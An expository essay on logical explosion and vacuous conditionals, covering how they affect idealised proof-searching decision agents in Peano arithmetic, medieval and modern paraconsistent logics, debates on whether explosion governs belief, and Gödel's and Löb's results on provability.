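# Logical explosion in agents that act on proofs

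## Theories, proofs and agents that act on them

In classical logic, a set of axioms that proves both a sentence and its negation also proves every other sentence. Logicians call this *explosion*. Similarly, axioms that refute a sentence P also prove "if P then Q" for every sentence Q. These facts don't cause much trouble in ordinary mathematics, but they can for a program that chooses actions by looking for proofs about their results, because a proof of the wrong conditional can lead it to make a bad choice.

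Around 2010, writers on decision theory began to specify such programs precisely. The programs are thought experiments, far too slow for practical use. In *Embedded Agency*, a survey of the difficulties facing an agent that is part of the world it acts on, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain why they are still worth studying. An agent that can work out its own action in advance has trouble making sense of what its other actions would lead to, even when it has a full description of the world and only has to pick the larger of two sums of money.

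### Theories, proofs and truth

A theory is a set of axioms with rules of inference. A proof is a finite sequence of sentences, each of which is an axiom or follows from earlier ones by a rule, and a theorem is a sentence that stands at the end of some proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* adds a condition that matters a good deal for programs: a mechanical procedure must be able to tell whether a given sentence is an axiom and whether a given step obeys the rules. Checking a proof is therefore routine work for a computer, however hard the proof was to find. (Usage varies. *The Unprovability of Consistency*, a chapter of logic lecture notes, reserves the word "theory" for the whole set of theorems.)

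A theory is inconsistent if it proves some sentence and its negation, and otherwise consistent. The lecture notes give two other definitions of consistency: the theory does not prove a fixed contradiction, written ⊥, or there is at least one sentence it does not prove. All three definitions are equivalent in classical logic. The last one looks weak, and it is equivalent to the others only because of explosion.

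Soundness is a stronger property than consistency. A theory about the natural numbers is sound if all its theorems are true of the natural numbers. A sound theory is always consistent, since a sentence and its negation are never both true, but a consistent theory may be unsound. Unlike soundness, consistency can be defined without a notion of truth, using only facts about which strings of symbols the rules can produce.

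The "if ... then" of these theories is the material conditional, and a table of truth values defines it completely:

| P | Q | if P then Q |
|---|---|---|
| true | true | true |
| true | false | false |
| false | true | true |
| false | false | true |

Only the second row makes the conditional false. "If 7 is even, then 7 is divisible by 4" and "if 7 is even, then 7 is not divisible by 4" are therefore both true, and they do not conflict because their shared premise is false. In everyday speech, "if I drop this glass, it will break" implies some connection between the dropping and the breaking, and speakers reject "if I drop this glass, it will sing" even if the glass is never dropped. The truth table does not represent such a connection. This causes no problems for mathematicians, who use a conditional by first establishing P and then inferring Q, because in a sound theory nobody ever establishes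 a false P. But an agent that compares several possible actions also uses conditionals about actions it will not perform.

### Arithmetic as a language for proofs

Most of the work on proof-searching agents uses Peano arithmetic (PA), the standard first-order theory of the natural numbers. "First-order" means that its variables range over numbers, not sets of numbers. A few axioms govern zero, addition, multiplication and the successor operation, which takes each number to the next. PA also has induction: if a formula holds of 0, and holds of x + 1 whenever it holds of x, then it holds of every number. Each formula yields its own induction axiom, so PA has infinitely many axioms, but a program can easily check whether a formula is one of them.

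The language of PA is about numbers, but it can describe sentences and proofs through a code. We assign a number to each symbol, then use elementary number theory to encode a sequence of numbers as a single number. This gives every sentence a code number, and every proof too, since a proof is a sequence of sentences. A machine can convert an expression to its code number and back. "The number x codes a proof of the sentence with code y" is then a statement about two numbers, and for any particular pair of numbers, PA proves the statement if it is true and refutes it if it is false.

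The sentence □P abbreviates "there is a number x that codes a proof of P". Strictly, □P contains only the numeral for P's code, not P itself, according to the lecture notes. The difference between proving P and proving □P is more important. If a theory proves P, some number codes that proof, and the theory can verify this, so it also proves □P. If a sound theory proves □P, then □P is true and a proof of P exists, but consistency alone does not guarantee this.

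In arithmetic, ⊥ is usually the sentence 0 = 1, and □⊥ is then an arithmetical sentence meaning that the theory is inconsistent. This sentence gives a simple example of a consistent theory that proves something false. In *PA is consistent*, a message to a mailing list on the foundations of mathematics, Solovay (2004) added the axiom "PA is inconsistent" to PA to form a theory called PA*. If PA* proved a contradiction, PA would refute the added axiom and so prove its own consistency, which Gödel's second incompleteness theorem of 1931 rules out if PA is consistent. So PA* is consistent if PA is, but it proves the false sentence "PA is inconsistent", which is one of its axioms. For readers who doubt that PA is consistent, Solovay pointed out that the same construction works with Robinson's Q, a much weaker theory that lacks induction.

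The new axiom of PA* states that some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, without giving the number. PA* also proves, for each of 0, 1, 2 and so on, that this number does not code such a proof. The axiom and these infinitely many theorems cannot all be true of the natural numbers. They still don't lead to a contradiction in PA*, because a proof has only finitely many lines and the axiom is consistent with any finite number of these theorems.

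A post on the Oxford University Press blog (2016) draws further consequences from a theory of this kind, PA*. PA* contains everything in PA, so a proof of a contradiction in PA would also be one in PA*, and PA* can prove this. PA* therefore proves its own inconsistency, although it is consistent. Adding the true axiom "PA* is consistent" produces an inconsistent theory. A program that relied on PA* would never derive a contradiction from it, but it would act on some falsehoods, including some about what PA* can prove.

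### Self-reference and proof oracles

To prove anything about what a program will do, a theory needs a sentence that describes the program, and a program that searches for such sentences about itself needs its own source code. It can obtain the code without reading any file, using a technique called quining. The programmer writes a template, which is the text of the whole program with one gap in it. The finished program stores this template as a string, and its first instructions put a quoted copy of the template into the gap. The result is the program's exact source code, and the remaining instructions can print it or look for theorems about it. Demski and Garrabrant use quining to let an agent and its universe, two short programs, refer to each other. The diagonal lemma is the counterpart in arithmetic. For any formula F(x) with one free variable, one can construct a sentence D such that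 the theory proves "D if and only if F holds of the code of D". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cautions that the lemma gives D and the statement about its code the same truth value but not the same meaning. A program's name can then appear in an arithmetical sentence. *Formulas of arithmetic that behave like decision agents* (2012) explains that the name is shorthand for the formula that defines the program's output.

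A program can search for a proof of P by listing all the theorems of PA one after another. If P is a theorem, the program will eventually find it, but if P is not a theorem, the search goes on forever. No program can decide in every case whether P is a theorem. Slepnev (2010), in *What a reduction of “could” could look like*, avoided the endless search by setting a maximum length for proofs. That length is an arbitrary constant, and there may be a proof that is only slightly longer.

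Later versions instead use a proof oracle, a hypothetical device that determines whether a given sentence is provable. *A model of UDT with a halting oracle* (Slepnev 2011) gets one from a halting oracle, which determines whether any ordinary program ever stops. To find out whether PA proves P, one writes a program that goes through all proofs and stops at the first proof of P, then uses the halting oracle to check whether that program stops. Nobody can build either device, but the idealisation simplifies matters. *UDT with Known Search Order* (Benson-Tilsen 2014) notes that with an oracle, "there is a proof" and "the agent will find a proof" amount to the same thing. PA can still describe such an agent, since the oracle's answer about P corresponds to the truth or falsity of the sentence □P.

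### A proof-based agent

Let U be a program that represents the universe and returns a number, the utility, which measures how good the outcome is. Somewhere in its course U runs the agent, a program A that returns an action. Both programs are deterministic, and A has the source code of both. In its plain form the agent works as follows:

```
A():
    for each available action a:
        look for a utility u such that the theory proves
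            "if A() = a, then U() = u"
        if there is one, record the pair (a, u)
    return the action from the recorded pair with the highest u
```

Slepnev's first example was Newcomb's problem. A predictor puts 1,000 dollars in one box, and puts a million in a second box only if it expects the player to take the second box alone. The player then takes either the second box (action 1) or both (action 2). Slepnev's universe program calls the agent twice, once to fill the boxes and once to make the choice, so the prediction is always right. One can prove from the universe program alone that if A() = 1 then U() = 1,000,000, and that if A() = 2 then U() = 1,000. The agent compares the two numbers and returns 1.

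A reader of that post asked why proofs were needed, when one could replace every call to the agent with a fixed action and run the universe program to see the result. Slepnev conceded that this simpler method does about as well when all the calls are explicit. But the universe may contain a second program, written differently, that provably returns the same value as A. Substitution would miss that program, while a proof search can establish the equivalence and take both programs into account. Benson-Tilsen keeps A's own output in the premise for much the same reason, as he wants to understand agents that can recognise copies of themselves by deduction.

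The pseudocode does not specify the order in which the agent tries the candidate values of u, which matters if the theory proves the conditional for more than one of them. Benson-Tilsen gives each action an ordered list of utilities, has the agent record the first provable one, and breaks ties in favour of the highest-numbered action. The pseudocode also does not specify what the agent should do when it finds no utility for some action. Slepnev's oracle version gives up in that case.

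The method is also odd because the agent rejects actions using conditionals with false premises. A is a deterministic program without inputs, so its output is fixed before it runs, and exactly one of the premises "A() = a" that the agent considers is true. By the truth table, the conditionals for all the other actions are true whatever utility they mention. In Newcomb's problem the agent found informative conditionals because it derived them from the way U turns an action into a utility, but the pseudocode doesn't require that kind of derivation.

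### Two dangers

Explosion threatens such an agent if the theory itself is inconsistent, because of its axioms or its rules. Every sentence is then a theorem, including "if A() = a, then U() = u" for every action and every utility, so the oracle answers yes to each query and the evaluation of every action becomes unreliable. Benson-Tilsen's agent would record the first utility on each list. If all the lists began with the same number, the tie-breaking rule would make it return the highest-numbered action in every universe, whatever that action did there.

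The other danger can arise even when the theory is consistent and sound. Suppose PA correctly proves "A() ≠ a", meaning that the agent will not take action a. Then PA also proves "if A() = a, then U() = u" for every u. Benson-Tilsen observes that such a statement holds by accident and has no bearing on what agents that take action a would bring about. A conditional "if P then Q" is vacuous when it is provable only because the theory refutes P. The agent cannot tell a vacuous conditional from an informative one, since its procedure checks only whether a proof exists. All the theorems involved are true, and the theory still leaves many sentences unproved. Only conditionals about the refuted action are affected, but having uninformative conditionals about one action is enough to upset the agent's comparison of that action with the rest.

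Refutable premises of this kind are common. If A is an ordinary program that stops, PA can follow its computation step by step, prove what it returns, and so refute the claim that it returns anything else. Slepnev illustrated this by remarking that in a computable universe one can prove that a different choice would have made Santa appear. Whether this leads the agent to a bad choice depends on which proofs it finds and in what order.

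Unsound theories are easy to confuse with inconsistent ones in this setting, as Slepnev at first did. In one step of his 2011 argument, he supposes that a theory proves "A() ≠ 1" while the agent returns 1. He concluded that the theory would be inconsistent, then changed the word to "unsound" after a reader objected. The theory has proved a false sentence, but it need not also prove "A() = 1", and without that second proof there is no contradiction to cause an explosion.

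## How a contradiction proves anything, from the twelfth century on

Explosion follows from rules for "and", "or" and "not" that people use in ordinary argument, so it doesn't have to be added to logic as a separate rule. Logicians in Paris noticed this in the twelfth century. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* (1996) credits the discovery to William of Soissons, one of the Parvipontani, the followers of Adam of the Little Bridge. William's writings are lost, but other writers recorded versions of the argument, which his contemporaries compared to a siege engine. Alexander Neckam, an English scholar active around 1200, started from "Socrates is a human being and Socrates is not a human being" and concluded that Socrates is a stone.

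At the time, logicians disagreed about what it means for one statement to follow from another. Peter Abelard (1079–1142) had considered two answers. The first was that a conclusion follows if the premises cannot be true while the conclusion is false, in which case a contradiction implies everything because it is never true. The second was that a conclusion follows only if the sense of the premises contains it, so a statement about Socrates being human implies nothing about stones. Abelard preferred the second because he thought it agreed with Aristotle's principle that the same thing cannot follow both from a statement and from its denial. In the 1130s Alberic of Paris found a difficulty in Abelard's position, and the Parvipontani adopted the first account and accepted its odd results. William's argument gave them support beyond the definition, because it reaches an arbitrary conclusion in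 small steps and an opponent has to say which step is wrong.

Explosion became standard only in the late nineteenth century, with the mathematical logic of Boole, Frege and Russell. C. I. Lewis and C. H. Langford restated the medieval argument in their textbook *Symbolic Logic* (1932), and the argument is now usually named after Lewis.

### The argument line by line

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
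|---|---|---|
| 1 | P and not-P | the contradiction |
| 2 | P | from line 1, by conjunction elimination |
| 3 | P or Q | from line 2, by disjunction introduction |
| 4 | not-P | from line 1, by conjunction elimination |
| 5 | Q | from lines 3 and 4, by disjunctive syllogism |

Conjunction elimination is the inference from an "and" sentence to either of its parts. Disjunction introduction is the inference from P to "P or Q". The "or" of logic is inclusive, meaning that at least one part is true, so adding an alternative to a true sentence keeps it true. Disjunctive syllogism is reasoning by elimination. If at least one of two things holds and one of them doesn't, the other does.

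Q first appears in line 3, where the rule allows any sentence. In an agent's theory, P might be "A() = 1" and Q might be "U() = 1,000,000". The same five lines with "U() ≠ 1,000,000" in place of Q prove the opposite, so the theory also contradicts itself about the utility.

In his lectures on the foundations of mathematics, Ludwig Wittgenstein suggested containing the damage by forbidding any inference from a contradiction. Alan Turing, who attended, replied that one could still reach any conclusion without going through the contradiction. Sgaravatti (2025), in *Explosion and Reasoning*, grants that Turing was right on the technical point. The table shows why. If a theory proves P in one place and not-P in another, line 1 is unnecessary, and no later line joins the two into a single sentence. A program that stopped whenever it derived something of the form "P and not-P" would therefore not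 detect the inconsistency. Sgaravatti thinks Wittgenstein might have done better to allow only conclusions that follow from a consistent part of the premises, but such a rule requires knowing which parts are consistent.

### From a refuted premise to a vacuous conditional

An almost identical derivation produces the vacuous conditional. Here the theory has proved only not-P, and P is assumed for the sake of argument.

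| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | not-P | a theorem |
| 2 | P | supposition |
| 3 | P or Q | from line 2, by disjunction introduction |
| 4 | Q | from lines 1 and 3, by disjunctive syllogism |
| 5 | if P then Q | from lines 2 to 4, by conditional proof |

Conditional proof is the rule that if one can derive Q after supposing P, one may assert "if P then Q" and drop the supposition. The proof is even shorter for the material conditional, because its truth table makes "if P then Q" equivalent to "not-P or Q", which follows from not-P by disjunction introduction alone.

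A logic with both conditional proof and modus ponens, the rule that infers Q from P and "if P then Q", has either both of these results or neither. Given explosion, Q follows from P and not-P, and conditional proof turns this into a derivation of "if P then Q" from not-P. Conversely, if not-P always yields "if P then Q", then a theory that proves both P and not-P also proves Q by modus ponens.

Explosion, however, requires the theory to prove both P and not-P, while the vacuous conditional requires only not-P, so a consistent theory can prove the conditional.

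Lewis disliked the material conditional for this reason and proposed a stricter one, on which P implies Q only if it is impossible for P to be true and Q false. P no longer implies everything just because it is false, but an impossible P still does, and Lewis accepted this. His strict conditional would be little help to a proof-based agent, because the action a deterministic program without inputs returns is a mathematical fact, and a false statement about it is usually taken to be impossible. Philosophers call conditionals with impossible premises counterpossibles, and the Parvipontani and their rivals were already arguing about them.

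### The cost of finding a contradiction

Once a proof reaches a contradiction, four more lines are enough to prove any sentence. Suppose the shortest proof of a contradiction, a sentence of the form "P and not-P", has a million lines. Every sentence in the language then has a proof of at most a million and four lines. Proofs of longer sentences contain more symbols, because the sentence itself has to appear in them, but the number of extra lines is the same.

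An agent like Slepnev's of 2010 examines proofs only up to a fixed length. If that limit is well below a million lines, the agent never completes an explosive proof from a contradiction of this kind, but it may still be misled, since at least one of the two contradictory sentences is false and may have a much shorter proof. If the limit is somewhat above a million lines, the agent can prove every conditional about its actions that is short enough for the proof to fit. The length of the proof does not protect an agent with a proof oracle.

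The length of a proof is also a poor guide to its difficulty for people. The first volume of Gottlob Frege's *Grundgesetze der Arithmetik*, his attempt to derive arithmetic from logic, had been in print since 1893 when Bertrand Russell wrote to him in 1902 about a contradiction that follows from its axioms in only a few lines. In modern terms, the contradiction comes from the principle that for every condition there is a set of exactly those things that satisfy it. By this principle, there is a set r of exactly those things that are not members of themselves, so r is a member of r if and only if r is not a member of r. If r were a member of itself, it would not be one, so it is not a member of itself, and in that case it is one.

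According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, no general algorithm can detect logical falsehood, so removing the contradictions found in a theory does not guarantee that none remain.

### What follows from 0 = 1

In arithmetic, a contradiction spreads even without the five-line argument. Suppose that a theory proves 0 = 1. For any number s, multiply both sides by s:

0 × s = 1 × s, and therefore 0 = s.

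Every number then equals 0. The universe program U returns a number, so U() = 0. Any utility u that the agent might consider also equals 0, so U() = u. A conditional holds whenever its second part does, so the theory also proves "if A() = a, then U() = u" for every action a and every utility u. The derivation uses only the ordinary behaviour of equality and multiplication.

For this reason, the best-known attempt to remove explosion from constructive logic does not help much in arithmetic. In 1937 the Norwegian logician Ingebrigt Johansson published minimal logic, which he made by removing explosion from intuitionistic logic, a logic that does not assume "P or not-P" for every P. Minimal logic treats not-P as an abbreviation for "if P then ⊥". One can infer ⊥ from P and not-P by modus ponens, but no rule leads from ⊥ to an arbitrary sentence. The five-line argument therefore fails at its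 last step, from "P or Q" to Q. That step has to cover the case in which P holds, but P and not-P give only ⊥, and getting from ⊥ to Q would require explosion.

Even in pure logic, minimal logic gives only partial protection against explosion. It defines not-Q as "if Q then ⊥", which holds for every Q if ⊥ holds. A contradiction therefore proves the negation of every sentence, though it doesn't prove every sentence.

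In arithmetic, where ⊥ usually stands for 0 = 1, a contradiction proves every sentence, even in minimal logic. The contradiction gives 0 = 1, and multiplying both sides by any number shows that the number equals 0, so every equation follows. Minimal logic then allows every other sentence to be proved from simpler ones. An "and" sentence follows from its two parts, an "or" sentence from either part, a conditional from its second part, and a statement about all numbers or some number from its instances.

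The vacuous conditional can be proved again in the same way. Suppose that the theory proves "A() ≠ 1", which in minimal logic means "if A() = 1, then 0 = 1". Now suppose that A() = 1. Then 0 = 1, so U() = u by multiplication. Conditional proof gives "if A() = 1, then U() = u" for every u.

One could instead treat ⊥ as a symbol with no special rules and write the axiom that 0 differs from 1 as "if 0 = 1, then ⊥". A contradiction would then yield ⊥ and all negated sentences, but no new equations. But the theory would lose reasoning by elimination, so it could not in general conclude that A() = 2 from "A() = 1 or A() = 2" and "A() ≠ 1". Removing explosion also does not block Curry's paradox, a self-referential argument that proves an arbitrary sentence without using negation.

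### Which step to give up

A logic is paraconsistent if a contradiction in it does not imply every sentence. The five-line argument uses only a few familiar inferences, so anyone who wants such a logic has to give up one of them. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paraconsistent Logic* describes the aim as separating inconsistency, a feature of a theory that may call for repair or further study, from triviality, the disaster in which every sentence holds.

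Abelard's containment account rules out line 3. It requires the premises to contain the sense of the conclusion, so "P or Q" does not follow from P, which does not contain the sense of Q. Giving up disjunction introduction stops both explosion and the derivation of the vacuous conditional, but it also blocks harmless inferences. A theory that proves x = 3 could not prove that x is 3 or greater than 10, and programs and mathematicians often need to weaken a result in this way so that a later theorem applies.

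Most critics have preferred to reject line 5. Logicians at Cologne did so in the late fifteenth century, and so did Alan Anderson and Nuel Belnap, who developed relevance logic in Pittsburgh from work that Wilhelm Ackermann published in 1956. Disjunctive syllogism depends on not-P excluding P. If a theory may contain both, then "P or Q" may hold only because P does, and not-P gives no reason to infer Q.

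Relevance logicians also object that the conclusion of an explosive argument has nothing to do with its premises. In their logics, a conditional "A → B" can be a logical truth only if A and B share at least one basic sentence, which excludes "(P and not-P) → Q". Richard Routley and Robert Meyer gave such logics a semantics in 1972. Each possible world w in their models has a partner world w*, and not-A is true at w when A is false at w*. If A is true at w but false at w*, then A and not-A are both true at w, and an unrelated sentence Q may still be false there.

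The relevant conditional satisfies modus ponens, and logic alone does not derive it from not-P, so as far as logic goes it spares a proof-based agent both dangers. But relevant logic gives up disjunctive syllogism, which such an agent uses whenever it works out its action by excluding the others. Arithmetic can also bring the vacuous conditional back. Suppose the theory proves A() = 2. Replacing A() by 2 turns the premise "A() = 1" into "2 = 1". Subtracting 1 from each side gives "1 = 0", and multiplication then gives any equation, including "U() = u". These steps are all about numbers, so requiring the premise and conclusion to share content does not rule them out. If a relevant arithmetic allows them under its conditional, it proves "A() = 1 → U() = u" for every u.

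### The Logic of Paradox

Graham Priest's Logic of Paradox (1979), whose basic idea Florencio Asenjo had given earlier, rejects disjunctive syllogism by changing the truth values. A sentence can be true only, false only, or both true and false. If a sentence is both, so is its negation. True only ranks highest, both ranks in the middle, and false only ranks lowest. "P or Q" has the higher of the values of P and Q, and "P and Q" has the lower. An inference is valid if its conclusion is at least true (true only or both) whenever all its premises are.

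Now let P be both true and false, and let Q be false only.

| Sentence | Value | At least true? |
|---|---|---|
| P | both | yes |
| not-P | both | yes |
| P or Q | both | yes |
| if P then Q (that is, not-P or Q) | both | yes |
| Q | false only | no |

P and not-P are at least true while Q is not, so explosion is invalid. Lines 1 to 4 of the medieval argument are at least true under this assignment, but the argument fails at line 5, which infers Q from "P or Q" and not-P by disjunctive syllogism.

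The table also contains a counterexample to modus ponens. P and "if P then Q" are at least true, but Q isn't. The Logic of Paradox with the material conditional therefore loses the most common way of using a conditional. A proof-based agent that had concluded it would take action 1 could no longer infer the utility from "if A() = 1, then U() = 1,000,000". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions one remedy, adding another conditional of the kind that relevance logicians use.

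The Logic of Paradox still allows vacuous conditionals. In it, "if P then Q" means "not-P or Q", and an "or" sentence takes the higher of its two values, so the conditional is at least true whenever not-P is. The inference from "A() ≠ 1" to "if A() = 1, then U() = u" is therefore valid for every u. An agent that looks for such conditionals would find them just as it does in classical logic, even if its theory is consistent and every theorem is true and not also false.

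The Logic of Paradox had to give up modus ponens because keeping it would have brought back explosion through the vacuous conditional. With modus ponens, a theory with both P and not-P could derive "if P then Q" from not-P, and then use P to derive Q. *The Logic of Paradox as a substructural logic* (2026) describes Priest's logic as having the same valid formulas as classical logic but differing over which inferences are valid. Even the formula "if P and not-P, then Q" is still valid in it, but one cannot use the formula to derive Q from the contradiction.

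So the Logic of Paradox would help an agent with a contradiction in some unrelated part of its theory, since that contradiction would no longer produce theorems about every action. It would not help an agent that has correctly proved that it does not take a certain action.

Priest believes that some contradictions are true, among them the liar sentence "This sentence is not true". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy stresses that the logic does not require this belief. One can read the three values as a record of what someone has accepted or asserted, and people sometimes assert contradictory things.

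### Conflicting reports and consistent subsets

Belnap adopted a reading of this kind in "How a Computer Should Think" (1977). He imagined a computer that answers questions by drawing inferences from a large store of information. The information comes from several sources, and the people who enter it make mistakes, so the computer will probably receive conflicting reports. Suppose one clerk records that a patient is diabetic and another records that the same patient is not. If the computer used classical logic, it would then answer yes when asked whether the patient is allergic to penicillin, and also yes when asked whether the patient is not allergic to it.

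Belnap gave each basic sentence one of four values, depending on whether the computer has been told that it is true, that it is false, both or neither. The rules for compound sentences resemble Priest's. The computer marks "not-A" as told true if A is marked as told false, and marks "A or B" as told true if at least one of A and B is marked as told true. In the example, the computer reports conflicting information about diabetes and none about the allergy.

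Adding the fourth value, neither, means that no sentence counts as true in every case. If the computer has received no reports about A, even "A or not-A" has the value neither. Reasoning by elimination fails for the same reason as in the Logic of Paradox. The vacuous conditional again holds in the form "not-P or Q", since a computer that has been told not-P counts the whole sentence as told true.

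Another approach keeps the rules of classical logic but restricts which premises one may use together. In 1948, Stanisław Jaśkowski published the first formal paraconsistent logic to be worked out in detail, which he modeled on a discussion. Each participant may be consistent while disagreeing with the others, and a sentence holds in the discussion if at least one participant asserts it. P and not-P can then both hold without implying Q. But "P and not-P" as a single assertion still implies everything, because no consistent participant would make it.

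Nicholas Rescher and Ruth Manor (1970) applied a similar idea to sets of premises. A maximal consistent subset is a consistent subset of the premises that would become inconsistent with the addition of any other premise. In their system, a conclusion follows if classical logic derives it from at least one such subset. Take the premises P, not-P and R, where R is unrelated to P. The maximal consistent subsets are {P, R} and {not-P, R}. R follows from both, "P and R" follows from {P, R}, and "not-P and R" follows from {not-P, R}. An unrelated Q follows from neither. The medieval argument fails because it derives "P or Q" from P and then needs the not-P of line 4, and no consistent subset contains both P and not-P.

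Rescher and Manor's method does not let us combine conclusions from different subsets. P follows and not-P follows, but "P and not-P" does not, so anyone who uses the results has to track which subset supports each one. The method is also impractical for a theory like PA, where no program can determine in general whether a set of axioms is consistent. It still allows the vacuous conditional, since the subset {not-P, R} yields "if P then Q" by ordinary classical logic. If the premises are consistent, the only maximal consistent subset is the whole set, so the method changes nothing.

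Mathematicians have sometimes reasoned in roughly this way without a formal theory of it. In the early calculus, they treated an infinitely small quantity as nonzero when dividing by it and as zero at the end of the calculation. Bryson Brown and Graham Priest (2004) proposed a reconstruction in which each of these assumptions belongs to a separate consistent "chunk", with rules for which results may pass between chunks. Someone has to choose these rules, which depend on the subject.

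Diderik Batens, a Belgian logician, tried to recover disjunctive syllogism wherever it does no harm. In his adaptive logics, a reasoner uses the rule on the presumption that the sentences involved are consistent, and withdraws the conclusion if a relevant contradiction appears. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates this with the premises p, "not-p or r", "not-r or s", not-s, and "s or t". From not-s and "s or t", the reasoner first infers t. Later, p and "not-p or r" give r, and r with "not-r or s" gives s. Since not-s is a premise, s is now contradictory, and the reasoner withdraws the inference to t. This is reasonable for a person revising opinions, but an agent that acts as soon as it finds a proof may already have acted on t.

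### Whether explosion tells anyone what to believe

All these logicians treat explosion as a fault to be repaired. An older and simpler response is that explosion is a correct claim about what follows from what, not a rule about what anyone should believe or do. Gilbert Harman argued in *Change in View* (1986) that logic should not be confused with a theory of how to change beliefs. Someone who believes P and "if P then Q", then sees strong evidence against Q, may do better to give up P than to accept Q. Logic establishes only that P, "if P then Q" and not-Q cannot all be true.

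Opponents of explosion reply by appealing to the role of logic in reasoning. Almost everybody has inconsistent beliefs. If explosion is valid, those beliefs imply every sentence, and if people are in some way committed to what their beliefs imply, they are committed to believing everything. Opponents consider this absurd and conclude that explosion is invalid. They often cite Niels Bohr's model of the atom, in which an electron circles the nucleus without losing energy. Maxwell's equations, on which the model also relied, require such an electron to radiate. Physicists did not infer arbitrary claims about electrons from this conflict, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that they should not have.

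In 2016 Florian Steinberger examined principles that might link implication to commitment and found each of them either too strong to be plausible or too weak to yield the absurd result. Pinder in 2017 and Caret in 2021 defended a modest principle, that people have a defeasible reason (one that other considerations can outweigh or cancel) to believe any logical consequence of their beliefs. Pinder also claimed that there are some sentences that people with inconsistent beliefs have no reason to believe. The two claims conflict if explosion is valid, so he rejected explosion. Caret argued instead that the invalidity of explosion best explains why competent thinkers don't infer everything from inconsistent beliefs.

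Sgaravatti answers both. He first argues that the principle they share is stronger than it looks. It implies that every belief has some reason in its favour merely because somebody holds it, and that reasons extend to all logical consequences, including those nobody has noticed. Philosophers have defended each idea, but Sgaravatti knows of no one who explicitly defends the two together. Harman, for example, accepted the first and rejected the second.

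Against Caret, Sgaravatti offers a different explanation of why scientists do not use explosion. To draw a conclusion competently, a person has to respond to the logical form of the premises, so someone who knowingly uses a contradiction to reach Q can see that the same method would have led just as easily to not-Q. A belief formed this way is unreliable, and it is not knowledge even if it happens to be true. Sensible people avoid such inferences whether or not explosion is valid, so their behaviour is poor evidence against its validity. A reviewer objected that the invalidity of explosion might still be the better explanation. Sgaravatti replied that his own explanation relies only on principles that both sides accept.

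He also points out that most paraconsistent logicians allow classical reasoning in situations they take to be consistent. If someone wrongly takes their beliefs about a subject to be consistent, the classical rules apply, and those beliefs imply everything. Rejecting explosion in general therefore doesn't fully remove the problem that motivated the rejection.

Pinder's argument needs a separate reply because it concerns the reasons people have, not the inferences they make. Sgaravatti suggests that if inconsistent beliefs give people a reason to believe every sentence, it is an "inert" reason, which disappears when they try to use it. Pinder had objected that reasons with no effect on what anyone ought to think are superfluous. Sgaravatti answers that Pinder's own principle already requires something similar, since it implies that people have reasons to believe consequences too complicated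 for any human to consider. He prefers to drop the principle. One could instead say that people have reason to believe whatever follows from a consistent subset of their beliefs. This is close to Rescher and Manor's rule, but it concerns reasons for belief, not logical consequence.

This is a good defence of explosion as a principle of logic, but it depends on abilities that a proof-based agent lacks. A person can notice that a conclusion came from a contradiction and decline to believe it. Sgaravatti allows for exceptions when the reasoning is so complex that a careful thinker relies on an inconsistency without realising it. He says that on some views of justification, it is not absurd that such a thinker has a reason to believe the conclusion. The agent is always in this position because its programmer turned a disputed principle about reasons into a fixed rule of action.

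## What a theory can prove about its own consistency, 1931 to 1955

A programmer who fears that an agent's theory is inconsistent might hope to find a proof of its consistency in the theory itself. Kurt Gödel discovered in 1931 that if a theory contains enough arithmetic and proves its own consistency, it is inconsistent. In 1955 Martin Löb extended the result to weaker kinds of self-trust. A theory's proof of its own consistency would be poor evidence anyway because, as the lecture notes *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* point out, an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency.

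### Three conditions on provability

Both results rest on three facts about the sentence □P. David Hilbert and Paul Bernays gave a more complicated version of them in a 1939 textbook, and Löb simplified it. In symbols, P → Q means "if P then Q", P ↔ Q means "P if and only if Q", and ¬P means "not-P".

| Name | Condition | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Necessitation | If the theory proves P, it proves □P. | Whatever the theory proves, it also proves to be provable. |
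| Distribution | The theory proves □(P → Q) → (□P → □Q). | If a conditional and its first part are provable, so is its second part. |
| Internal necessitation | The theory proves □P → □□P. | If P is provable, then it is provable that P is provable. |

PA satisfies all three. Necessitation holds because PA can verify the code number of any actual proof. Distribution holds because a proof of P → Q, followed by a proof of P and then the line Q, is a proof of Q by modus ponens. PA can describe this operation on code numbers and prove that it always produces a proof of Q. Internal necessitation takes more work because the argument for necessitation has to be carried out within PA. *Logic, Computability, and Incompleteness* estimates that the details fill about a dozen pages.

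Necessitation applies only to theorems, so it does not give P → □P for every sentence P. That formula means that if P is true, it is provable, but some true sentences of arithmetic are not provable in PA.

### Explosion inside the box

With the first two conditions, PA can prove that an inconsistency in PA would make every sentence provable.

| Line | Sentence | Justification |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ⊥ → P | explosion, as a theorem of logic |
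| 2 | □(⊥ → P) | from line 1, by necessitation |
| 3 | □(⊥ → P) → (□⊥ → □P) | distribution |
| 4 | □⊥ → □P | from lines 2 and 3, by modus ponens |

Line 4 means that if some number codes a proof of 0 = 1, then some number codes a proof of P, whatever P is. PA proves this conditional about itself without proving either 0 = 1 or □⊥.

Now let P be "if A() = a, then U() = u", meaning that action a leads to utility u. For every action a and utility u, PA proves that if PA is inconsistent, then PA proves P. An agent that uses PA to reason about its own search through PA's theorems can therefore work out how an inconsistency would affect that search.

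### Gödel's second theorem

Gödel's second incompleteness theorem applies to any theory that contains enough arithmetic, as PA does, and whose axioms a program can recognise. If such a theory is consistent, it does not prove ¬□⊥, the sentence that expresses its consistency.

Gödel's argument begins with a sentence G, supplied by the diagonal lemma, for which the theory proves G ↔ ¬□G. If the theory proved G, it would prove □G by necessitation and ¬□G by the equivalence, so a consistent theory does not prove G. This is part of Gödel's first theorem. The reasoning uses only elementary facts about proofs and can be carried out in PA, so PA proves ¬□⊥ → ¬□G. If PA also proved ¬□⊥, it would prove ¬□G, and therefore G. But if PA is consistent, it does not prove G, so it does not prove ¬□⊥ either.

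Line 4 above is equivalent to ¬□P → ¬□⊥, so if PA proved that even one sentence was unprovable in PA, it would also prove its own consistency. By the theorem, a consistent PA cannot do this. An agent that reasons in PA can sometimes prove that an unlimited search through PA's proofs will succeed, but if PA is consistent, the agent can never prove that such a search will fail. If a search for a proof of P has a length limit and fails, PA can prove that it fails, because there are only finitely many proofs to check.

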